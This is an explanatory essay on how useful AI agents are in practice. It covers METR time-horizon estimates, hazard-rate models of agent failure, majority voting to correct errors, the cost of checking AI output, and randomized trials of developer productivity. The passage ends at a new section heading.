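Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured 50% horizon, at about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly every task in the test. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

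METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

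The individual horizons are rough estimates, partly because METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 version of the test and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate was much less sensitive to these assumptions, with the horizon's doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation.

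In ordinary work, agents manage shorter tasks than these horizons suggest. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In OpenAI's own research work, agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models.

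The discrepancy may be larger at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR horizons for recent models from their scores on other benchmarks. These estimates were 33 times as long as the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are uncertain because the estimates are extrapolations, not METR measurements, but a large gap would remain even if the estimates were several times too long.

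An agent with a long horizon may also fail to get through a long list of short tasks. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The forty emails are likewise a task of a few seconds done forty times, so success depends on how often the agent fails on very short tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

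### Do agents have a half-life?

A theory of how success declines with length could fill in the missing 99% figure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Engineers call this a constant hazard rate, and it makes success decay like a radioactive element:

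P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life. A version of the paper published by the research organisation Forethought gives one possible reason, which is that a task may consist of a series of steps, each of which can end the attempt. This is the pⁿ model again, with minutes as steps. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would have about a 99.9% chance of getting through each minute without failing.

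Under this account, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5). The ratio is the same in the simple model, where an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row.

The theory fitted METR's original data reasonably well with just one number per agent. Ord nevertheless gave it up in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes a reanalysis by another researcher that allowed the hazard rate to change during a task:

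P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this formula is the half-life model, and when k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was significantly below 1 for every language model, at around 0.6. This is stronger evidence of falling risk than a better fit alone, because a more flexible formula always fits at least as well. For humans, k was about 0.37.

The choice of k matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal far from it. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two formulas give:

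| Chance of success | Task length if k = 1 | Task length if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The chance of success is higher with a constant hazard rate than with k = 0.6 on short tasks, but lower on long ones. For a 48-hour task, it is 6% with a constant hazard rate and 20% with k = 0.6.

METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than this one, and according to Ord its 99% horizon is twenty times as long. Ord slightly prefers the curve with the shorter horizon because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Another reason not to trust either curve that far out is that, with k = 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of half a second.

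Further evidence against a constant hazard rate comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how the difficulty of a task for AI varies with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a strong agent would fail about fifteen times as often on the thirty-minute tasks as on the two-minute ones.

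On the general job tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested, the leading models' success rate fell from 79% on tasks that take a person five minutes to 60% on tasks that take 24 hours. If the hazard rate were constant, a model with a 79% success rate on the five-minute tasks would have almost no chance of completing the 24-hour ones. The time a person needs to write a report may be a poor guide to how many chances a model has to make a mistake in writing one.

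A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling hazard rate even if agents didn't become more careful as they worked. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Someone who repeats the same job every week therefore learns more from testing an agent on it several times than from any horizon.

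### Correcting errors by voting

A majority vote over repeated runs, which would help with the expenses tool that fails at random, also works on single steps. With three runs, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, running each step three times and taking the majority answer raises that probability to 0.9997. Over a hundred steps, the chance of a perfect result rises from 37% to 97%, for three times the computation. Voting after every step is important because three runs of the whole job would each succeed only 37% of the time, and usually no two of them would be right.

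Meyerson and colleagues applied this idea to an extreme case in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that was right on 99.8% of moves would make its first mistake after about 500 moves on average.

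The researchers split the job into requests for a single move each. For each request, the model received only the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one, so its input didn't grow as the moves accumulated. The system repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to contain mistakes. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, it completed all the moves without an error.

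To see why a lead of three votes is enough, suppose that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for independent votes. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then

(1 − p)³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

If each answer is correct with probability p = 0.99, the vote picks a wrong answer in about one step in a million, which gives only a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. With p = 0.998, the error rate falls to about one in 124 million, and the chance of completing the puzzle rises to 99%. With voting, a small improvement in the accuracy of a single answer therefore greatly raises the chance of completing the puzzle. Most steps need only three answers, because the first three nearly always agree.

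A few lines of conventional code can also solve the puzzle in seconds. The experiment is evidence that error correction can make a long chain of model calls dependable, but the researchers had already worked out the steps and written instructions for each one, which is a large part of the job in most office work.

Voting can't correct errors that recur on every run, like those of the currency-blind tool. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, and half of those errors come from steps it misreads on every run. A majority vote of three removes nearly all the random errors but none of the repeated ones. The chance of completing a hundred steps without an error then rises from 37% to only 60%, and more votes barely raise it further. Such repeated errors can be common, as with GPT-5's wrong patches in Mehta's study.

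Finally, someone has to tell which answers agree. This is trivial for a puzzle move or the amount on a receipt, but harder for edited ledgers, because two versions may mean the same thing despite different layouts, or mean different things because of a single digit. Laban and colleagues had to write a separate comparison program for each of their 52 domains. The general-purpose similarity measures they tried, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

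## When checking the output takes longer than doing the task

Voting over repeated runs doesn't remove a model's recurring errors, so a user who needs a correct answer often still has to check it. The model then saves time only if checking the answer takes less time than doing the task.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With a model, the user spends P minutes writing the request and waiting for the reply, then V minutes checking the output. The model succeeds with probability p. If the check finds every error and the user redoes failed work by hand, the expected time is

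P + V + (1 − p)H

This is shorter than H only when

p > (P + V)/H

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. The average net time saved is pH − P − V. The table gives both for a thirty-minute task with three minutes of prompting and waiting.

| Minutes to check | Break-even success rate | Net minutes saved if the model succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 23 |
| 6 | 30% | 18 |
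| 12 | 50% | 12 |
| 20 | 77% | 4 |
| 27 | 100% | −3 |

Even a model that is always right saves no time if checking its output takes 27 minutes, because half an hour has passed before the user knows the output is right. If the check takes one minute, it is still worth trying a model that fails four times in five.

People often repair a bad output instead of starting again, which lowers the break-even rate. If the check takes 12 minutes and a repair takes 10, using the model saves time even if every output needs repair (3 + 12 + 10 = 25 minutes). But a repair can introduce new errors. If the user checks the repaired version for another 12 minutes, the break-even rate rises to 32%.

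### OpenAI's estimate for professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula to estimate how much time models could save professionals. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of slide decks, spreadsheets, reports and other work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other experts compared each model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

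Professionals reported needing 404 minutes on average for the tasks in the published part of the benchmark, which has 220 tasks. Reviewing a model's output took an expert 109 minutes. The table shows how fast the work would go with a model, as a multiple of the speed without one, under three assumptions. A value below 1 means the model slows the professional down.

| Model | Share of outputs that beat the professional's | No review at all | One attempt, then redo by hand if it fails | Repeated attempts until one succeeds |
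|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, so its break-even success rate was about 28%. Even if its work had beaten the professional's every time, the professional would have finished only about 3.6 times as fast, because the review alone takes more than a quarter as long as doing the task.

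Retrying until an attempt succeeds takes (P + V)/p minutes on average, which is less than H at the same success rates that make a single attempt worthwhile. Retrying therefore increases whatever saving or loss a single attempt would give on average. This assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. An agent that misreads the task the same way every time would never finish, while a user who improves the prompt after each failure would do better than the table suggests.

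The estimates for GPT-5 may be too low, because they treat every output that lost to the professional's as useless. When experts looked again at some of GPT-5's losing outputs, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Most of the others were usable. If a professional had to redo only the bad and catastrophic ones, trying GPT-5 once would make the work about 2.2 times as fast. The calculation also leaves out the time spent reviewing the professional's own work.

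Other omissions make the estimates too high. The formula doesn't include the time needed to write the request, although GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length. It assumes that reviewers find every failure. It multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, but models failed more often on longer tasks, which take longer to redo. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's failures.

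Success rates have probably risen since 2025, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A model below that standard can still save time if it succeeds often enough to make up for the time spent reviewing its output.

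### Errors that the check misses

Real checks miss some errors. Let d be the share of errors that the check catches, and L the cost of each missed error, in minutes. If someone claims the wrong amount for a work trip, for example, L includes the time that they and the accounts department later spend sorting it out. The expected cost of using the model is then

P + V + (1 − p)(dH + (1 − d)L)

Suppose the model succeeds at the 30-minute task 90% of the time, and a 12-minute check catches 80% of its errors. The best option depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

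| Cost of a missed error | By hand | Model, checked | Model, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 30 | 19.8 | 15 |
| 300 minutes | 30 | 23.4 | 33 |
| 600 minutes | 30 | 29.4 | 63 |
| 1,200 minutes | 30 | 41.4 | 123 |

Each check takes V minutes and saves (1 − p) · d · (L − H) minutes on average. With these numbers, it is best to skip the check if a missed error causes a loss of less than 180 minutes, to check if the loss is between 180 and 630 minutes, and to do the task by hand if the loss is greater.

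The "by hand" column assumes a person who never makes a mistake, which biases the comparison against the model. If the person gets the task wrong 2% of the time (the lower end of Panko's range for complex mental work) and nobody notices, errors that add 600 minutes each raise the average time for manual work from 30 minutes to 42. The average for the checked model rises only to about 30.4 minutes, because the person redoes few of the tasks. The checked model then saves almost 12 minutes per task, whereas the two methods were nearly tied before.

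Checking is also less worthwhile when the model is better. At a success rate of 99%, if a missed error loses 600 minutes, unchecked use takes 9 minutes on average and checked use takes more than 16, including time lost to missed errors. Checking saves time only if a missed error loses more than about 25 hours. But someone who never checks can't know whether the success rate is still 99%.

A conventional tool avoids much of this checking because one round of testing covers many uses. If a programmer tests the expenses script for two hours and people then use it 1,000 times, that is about seven seconds of testing per use. Checking 1,000 outputs from a model for 12 minutes each would take 200 hours. The seven-second figure holds only while new inputs resemble the tested ones. The first trip paid for in euros, for example, may require more testing.

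Checking a model's output can take little time per person if many people use the same copy. A translator who spends an hour checking a safety notice that 1,000 visitors will read spends less than four seconds per reader. If someone circulates an unchecked report, the total checking time grows with each reader who has to check it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that every reader who wants to rely on an unchecked scientific argument has to reconstruct it separately.

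### Which tasks are cheap to check

How long a check takes depends mostly on what the user has to do to find an error.

| How the user checks | Example | Verification cost |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the result | A friendlier version of an email the user has written | Seconds |
| Runs it | A script that renames holiday photos by date, tried on a copy of the folder | A minute or two |
| Repeats most of the work | Amounts copied from forty emails | About as long as the task |
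| Cannot check it alone | A statistical forecast, for a user who knows no statistics | An expert's time |

The length of an output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), the time needed to evaluate a contribution to research depends on how new it is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows and the consequences of a mistake. A one-line claim that two drugs are safe to take together may need more checking than a ten-page children's story.

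*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that differences in how hard the output is to verify explain which AI products caught on first. People can judge a chat reply, an image or a short piece of code within seconds. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) notes that automated tests also do much of programmers' checking. Someone still has to write tests that cover what matters, but the same tests can then check any number of attempts.

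Summaries are much harder to check. A reader can confirm a sentence in a summary by finding the matching passage, but has to read the whole document to learn whether the summary left out something important. A summary therefore saves little time for a reader who checks it properly.

As with legal cases, it takes longer to confirm that a cited source supports a claim than to confirm that the source exists. Even professional reviewers often skip these checks. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had received little guidance on checking citations, although they had more and more reasons to distrust them. They wanted help from AI but were unsure whether they could trust its verdicts.

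The time it takes to check an answer can even depend on what the answer is. Suppose a tenant uses a model to search 2,000 emails for the one in which the landlord promised to repair the boiler. If the model finds the email, the tenant can open it and confirm the promise in seconds. If the model finds no such email, the tenant can confirm that none exists only by searching again.

How long checking takes also depends on the user. Someone who reads English and Japanese can check a translated letter by reading both versions, which usually takes much less time than translating it. Someone who reads only English needs the translation more but can't check it at all. Participants in the programming contests studied in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) similarly couldn't reliably judge AI output in fields they didn't fully understand, and even those who meant to check everything sometimes ran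 out of time.

### How many errors people catch

The 80% detection rate in the example above may be optimistic. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh calls the time and mental energy people spend judging AI output the "verification burden", a term she links to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. People writing a report usually know when it is finished, but it is hard to know when to stop checking one, because the checker doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error would be or what it would look like.

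Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones. If the same is true of AI output, people will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and its users catch 80% of its errors, 2% of outputs contain mistakes that nobody catches. The rate is the same for a model that succeeds 98% of the time if its users have stopped checking.

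Fluent text makes checking harder, because people tend to find material more credible when it is easy to read. Checking is also discouraging, since people usually find nothing wrong. When they do find a mistake, they are less likely to fix it if the repair would take a lot of effort.

Feigh cites experiments that found faster work and one that found slower work, and writes that they do not establish a universal verification "tax". Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, covered her article under a headline stating that errors are erasing any productivity gains, which goes well beyond her evidence.

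*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports how professionals dealt with an error that is easy to miss. Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. All used the same coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. As the instructions mentioned, the data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute for that record.

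In the researchers' trials, an agent given only the instructions made a mistake called label leakage. It invented a rule for who counts as leaving, then trained a model to predict the result from the same data the rule used. If the rule is that anyone who works over 50 hours a week will leave, a model given everyone's hours can predict "leaving" almost perfectly without revealing anything about who actually leaves. The accuracy score, often above 90%, looks like success.

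Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. Ma and colleagues divided the participants into 8 experts and 12 novices, based on their experience and confidence in data science. Two experts realised that their models were circular, but no novice did. On questions about their own work afterwards, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%.

Expertise didn't help people who barely looked at the output. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One of them handed the work to several agents at once, ignored their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their work, but it was no better.

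Taking time to understand the work also left participants less time to finish it. Those who understood their work best completed 30% of the required parts on average, compared with 76% for the others. Two designers submitted everything the task required and scored zero for understanding.

The study is small and comes from one company, and Ma and colleagues chose the task because agents fail at it. Job applicants originally had several days to do the same exercise. Nobody did the main task without AI, so the results don't show how many people would have made the mistake on their own. But they show that a check can catch far fewer than 80% of errors when a wrong result looks correct.

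A check that weak can be worse than none. In the example with a 600-minute error, if a 12-minute check catches only 20% of errors, the expected total time is 63.6 minutes. That is slightly longer than the 63 minutes expected without checking and more than twice as long as doing the task by hand.

Explanations from the AI don't reliably help people decide when to overrule it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, compared people who screened proposals alone, with AI recommendations, or with AI recommendations and a written rationale. Both groups with AI help screened better than people working alone. Adding the rationale made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions, and it may have led them to reject more of the promising but unconventional proposals.

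### Why people skip the check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always did. Some didn't check because they used AI only for unimportant things. Others said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, which was to be quick.

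*AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output at work without evaluating it. That figure doesn't show how often they did so or whether they were wrong to. Skipping the check makes sense when mistakes are rare or harmless.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show mathematically that small differences between workers can lead to very different choices. In their model, a worker decides how likely they are to delegate a task to AI and how much effort s, from 0 to 1, to spend on checking the output. The chance of catching an error, φ(s), rises with effort, but each extra bit of effort adds less. A worker who catches an error redoes the task. If the AI succeeds with probability pₐ and the worker with probability q, a delegated task succeeds with probability

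pₐ + (1 − pₐ) · φ(s) · q

The worker weighs the value of success against the time and effort spent on the work, the checking and the corrections. For a given amount of checking, the worker's expected benefit changes linearly with the probability of delegating, so the worker should always delegate if delegating is worthwhile and never delegate if it isn't.

In the paper's example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and the worker values a success at 14 units more than a failure. If the worker is so bad at finding errors that checking isn't worthwhile, delegating gives up ten percentage points of success, worth 1.4 units, but saves the effort of doing the task. If that effort is equivalent to 1.3 units, the worker does the task by hand. If it is equivalent to 1.5, the worker delegates without checking, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%.

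In this example, the employer values success 26 units more than failure and bears only 30% of the worker's costs. When the worker switches to AI, the employer therefore loses 2.6 units because the task succeeds less often, and saves less than half a unit.

A worker's behavior can also change abruptly as they get better at finding errors. Suppose a task takes a fast worker only 0.5 units to do by hand. Nothing changes until the worker's ability to find errors reaches a threshold. The worker then delegates every task and puts in about 87% of the maximum checking effort, which catches about half of the AI's errors and raises the success rate from 75% to 78%.

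In this example, once a worker delegates everything, the effort they put into checking rises smoothly from zero as they get better at finding errors. The change from not checking to checking is abrupt under the simpler break-even rule, where a check always takes 12 minutes and is either worth doing or not.

Huang and colleagues assume in their basic model that workers know the success rates and costs, which few real workers do. The model is a mathematical argument, not a study of what people do. But it can explain why people leave output unchecked without assuming that they are lazy or too trusting. It also implies that a better AI system can lower the quality of some people's work by making it worthwhile for them to stop doing the task themselves.

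Catalini and colleagues extend a similar argument to the whole economy. They divide work into four kinds, based on the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

One argument is that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, while the need for human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall. More work therefore moves into the "runaway risk zone", where tasks are cheap to automate but expensive to verify. People and firms have a reason to use unverified output for these tasks because others bear part of the harm.

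The break-even formula shows how this happens. Suppose a missed error wastes 600 minutes in total, but only 100 of them fall on the person who used the model. Including time lost to missed errors, checked use takes that person 19.4 minutes on average and unchecked use takes 13. Skipping the check therefore saves them about six minutes but adds about 34 minutes for everyone combined. Lockey and Gillespie describe a real case in which the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised after a A$440,000 report for the Australian government turned out to contain several AI-generated errors.

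The forecast depends on verification staying expensive, which may not be true of every task. A good set of tests can check a program much faster than a person can. Catalini and colleagues call for heavy investment in tools that make verification cheaper, but they warn against having one AI system check another, because both may miss the same errors. Ma and colleagues encountered this problem when they used an OpenAI model to suggest grades for the participants' work. Two experts reviewed its 160 scores and changed only 15, but most of those changes concerned the validity of the trained models, where the AI grader had sometimes missed the label leakage.

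### Is it enough to check a sample?

A user might reasonably check only a sample of a model's outputs, as factories do with their products. This works well when only the overall result matters. For example, a shop that uses a model to sort 10,000 customer comments by topic can check 200 of them, estimate how often the model is wrong and correct the total for each topic.

Checking a random sample works less well when each output matters separately. If ten of a hundred invoices are wrong, checking twenty at random will find about two of the errors and leave about eight. When all the outputs look equally risky, the hundredth check takes as long as the first and has the same expected benefit, so it is worth checking either all of them or none, and a sample is mainly useful for deciding which.

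Partial checking can be worthwhile when the user can tell which outputs are riskier. *The Checking Problem* (2026) measured how much review a regulated firm would need to keep errors within a set tolerance. Reviewers had to check all of the output from a plain tool that didn't indicate its confidence. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they had to check only 49%, and errors stayed within the tolerance on new data in 17 of 20 configurations.

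That is a large saving, but three configurations failed, which is a reason to test the threshold before relying on it. A tool that also checked its own answers reduced the share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long and was the only version that exceeded the error limit. The paper also found that an evaluation that uses hindsight to pick outputs for review understates the workload by a factor of about 2.7. In the Princeton group's study, agents' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were right, so a threshold that works for one tool may not work for another.

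Users can also decide how much to check based on the type of task. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students to match their checking to how a tool fails at each kind of work. General-purpose models often invent references, so students should check every one, but they can spend less time checking work where errors are rarer.

Checking only what looks wrong is less promising. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered the question about checking said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This takes almost no time, but it misses errors that look plausible, such as the very high accuracy scores in the study of professionals.

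### Does checking teach the user something?

Time spent checking might not be wasted if the user learns from it, as when someone reads a long report to check a summary. An evaluator can subtract the value of that learning from V, but the user would have learned the same thing by reading the report without the summary, so the learning isn't a benefit of the model.

Checking AI output often teaches little about the subject. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials at a university, Feigh argues that students who check an explanation for accuracy use up time and memory without understanding the concept any better. The burden is greatest for weaker students, who have less of the knowledge needed to judge the explanation. Feigh also cites an analysis of 86 studies that found people remember what they produced themselves far better than what they only read.

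Some users learn more by checking the output than they would have learned without the model. A beginner who asks for a spreadsheet formula and tests it on a few rows may learn a function they had never heard of. Ma and colleagues found that participants who stayed closely involved in the work had a better understanding but got less done.

Regular users may also learn where a model tends to go wrong, which makes later checks faster and more accurate. Patwardhan and colleagues expect review times to fall as professionals get used to a task. This experience lowers V for later uses of the same kind, much as testing does for a script, though some of it can become outdated when the model changes.

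## Controlled experiments on time and quality

The break-even rule predicts whether a model saves time, but it needs a success rate and a checking time that few people know for their own work. Researchers can measure the total effect without these numbers by running an experiment in which people do some work with AI and some without, then comparing how long it took and how good it was.

### Why researchers assign AI at random

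Suppose a programmer uses AI for easy jobs, which take 30 minutes each, and does hard jobs, which take an hour each, without it. AI would appear to halve the time even if it made no difference to any of the jobs. If she used AI only when she was stuck, it would appear harmful. When a coin toss decides whether she may use AI for each job, both groups tend to include easy and hard jobs, and any remaining difference between the groups comes from the AI or from chance.

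Asking people how much time AI saved them is a poor substitute for a controlled experiment, because they normally do each job only once. Someone who finished a report in 50 minutes with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

### METR's first trial

Between February and June 2025, METR, the nonprofit that measures agents' time horizons, tested AI's effect on programmers' productivity and people's guesses about that effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

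The developers listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each job to allow or forbid generative AI. The developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 jobs, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

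A job counted as finished only after the developer had made any changes requested by the colleague who reviewed the code. The trial therefore measured the time to accepted work, not to a first draft. Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The raw averages gave +34%, but by chance the jobs with AI were somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that AI made jobs take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Almost everyone had expected the opposite.

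| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the jobs | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

At these averages, a job that takes 100 minutes by hand would take 119 with AI, while the developers' estimate implied 80. They wrongly believed AI saved them time, but they could tell long jobs from short ones, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

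That mistake may explain why developers kept using an optional tool that slowed them down, since they could have stopped if they had noticed. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, a benefit that completion times don't measure, so they may have accepted working more slowly.

### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reading its output. In the usable recordings of jobs with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it.

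If the 9% applies to the average job, reviewing and cleaning up took about 11 of the 119 minutes. The job would still have taken 108 minutes without that work, so it explains only part of the slowdown. Failed attempts probably explain some of the rest. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing away the result and doing it by hand. Much of that lost time would appear in the recordings as prompting, waiting or testing.

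Accepted code needed work as well. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer, for example, mentioned a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving old data.

AI seemed to slow developers less on unfamiliar work. One developer, using a programming feature for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. The measured slowdown was also smaller on kinds of tasks the developers had done less often, though the trial was too small to support strong conclusions about subgroups.

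Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they slowed down by a similar amount to the others, who showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours. Another possible cause is that developers did more than the job required when they used AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, which could mean extra features or just wordier code. However, developers who said AI had led them to expand their jobs were slowed down less than the rest.

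The main limit is the unusual setting. The participants were experts working on large, old projects they knew extremely well, which left less for a model to contribute. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI slows down most programmers, and they add that better models might speed up even this group.

### The second trial

METR started another trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe it and explain why they no longer trust the method. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they contributed more than 800 jobs from 143 projects. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

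| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear saving on its own. The change from +19% to −18% is more striking, because chance alone would produce a change that large only about one time in forty, assuming the two results are independent and the intervals are 95% intervals. But other things besides the tools had also changed between the trials.

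By late 2025, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some turned down METR's study because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

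Holding back jobs can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If she holds back three of the jobs that AI speeds up, the seven in the trial take 14 hours by hand and 12 with AI, a saving of only 14%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for those seven jobs, but they no longer represent her work.

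Some developers also failed to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest of these jobs, working without AI looks faster than it is. Timing had also become harder, because a developer who starts an agent and works on something else while it runs may not know how many minutes to count.

METR concludes that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that the new estimates are probably too low. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

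This reasoning assumes that developers held back the jobs on which AI would have saved the most time. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its participants were wrong about whether AI saved time at all. Still, people who overestimate every saving can know which jobs AI helps with most. Developers' dislike of working without AI is weaker evidence, because they may dislike the extra effort rather than the extra time. One developer compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and most people would resent that walk even if traffic made the car slower.

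METR's staff seem to have taken the first trial's results seriously. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, their estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work were the lowest of any subgroup.

### Comparing two models

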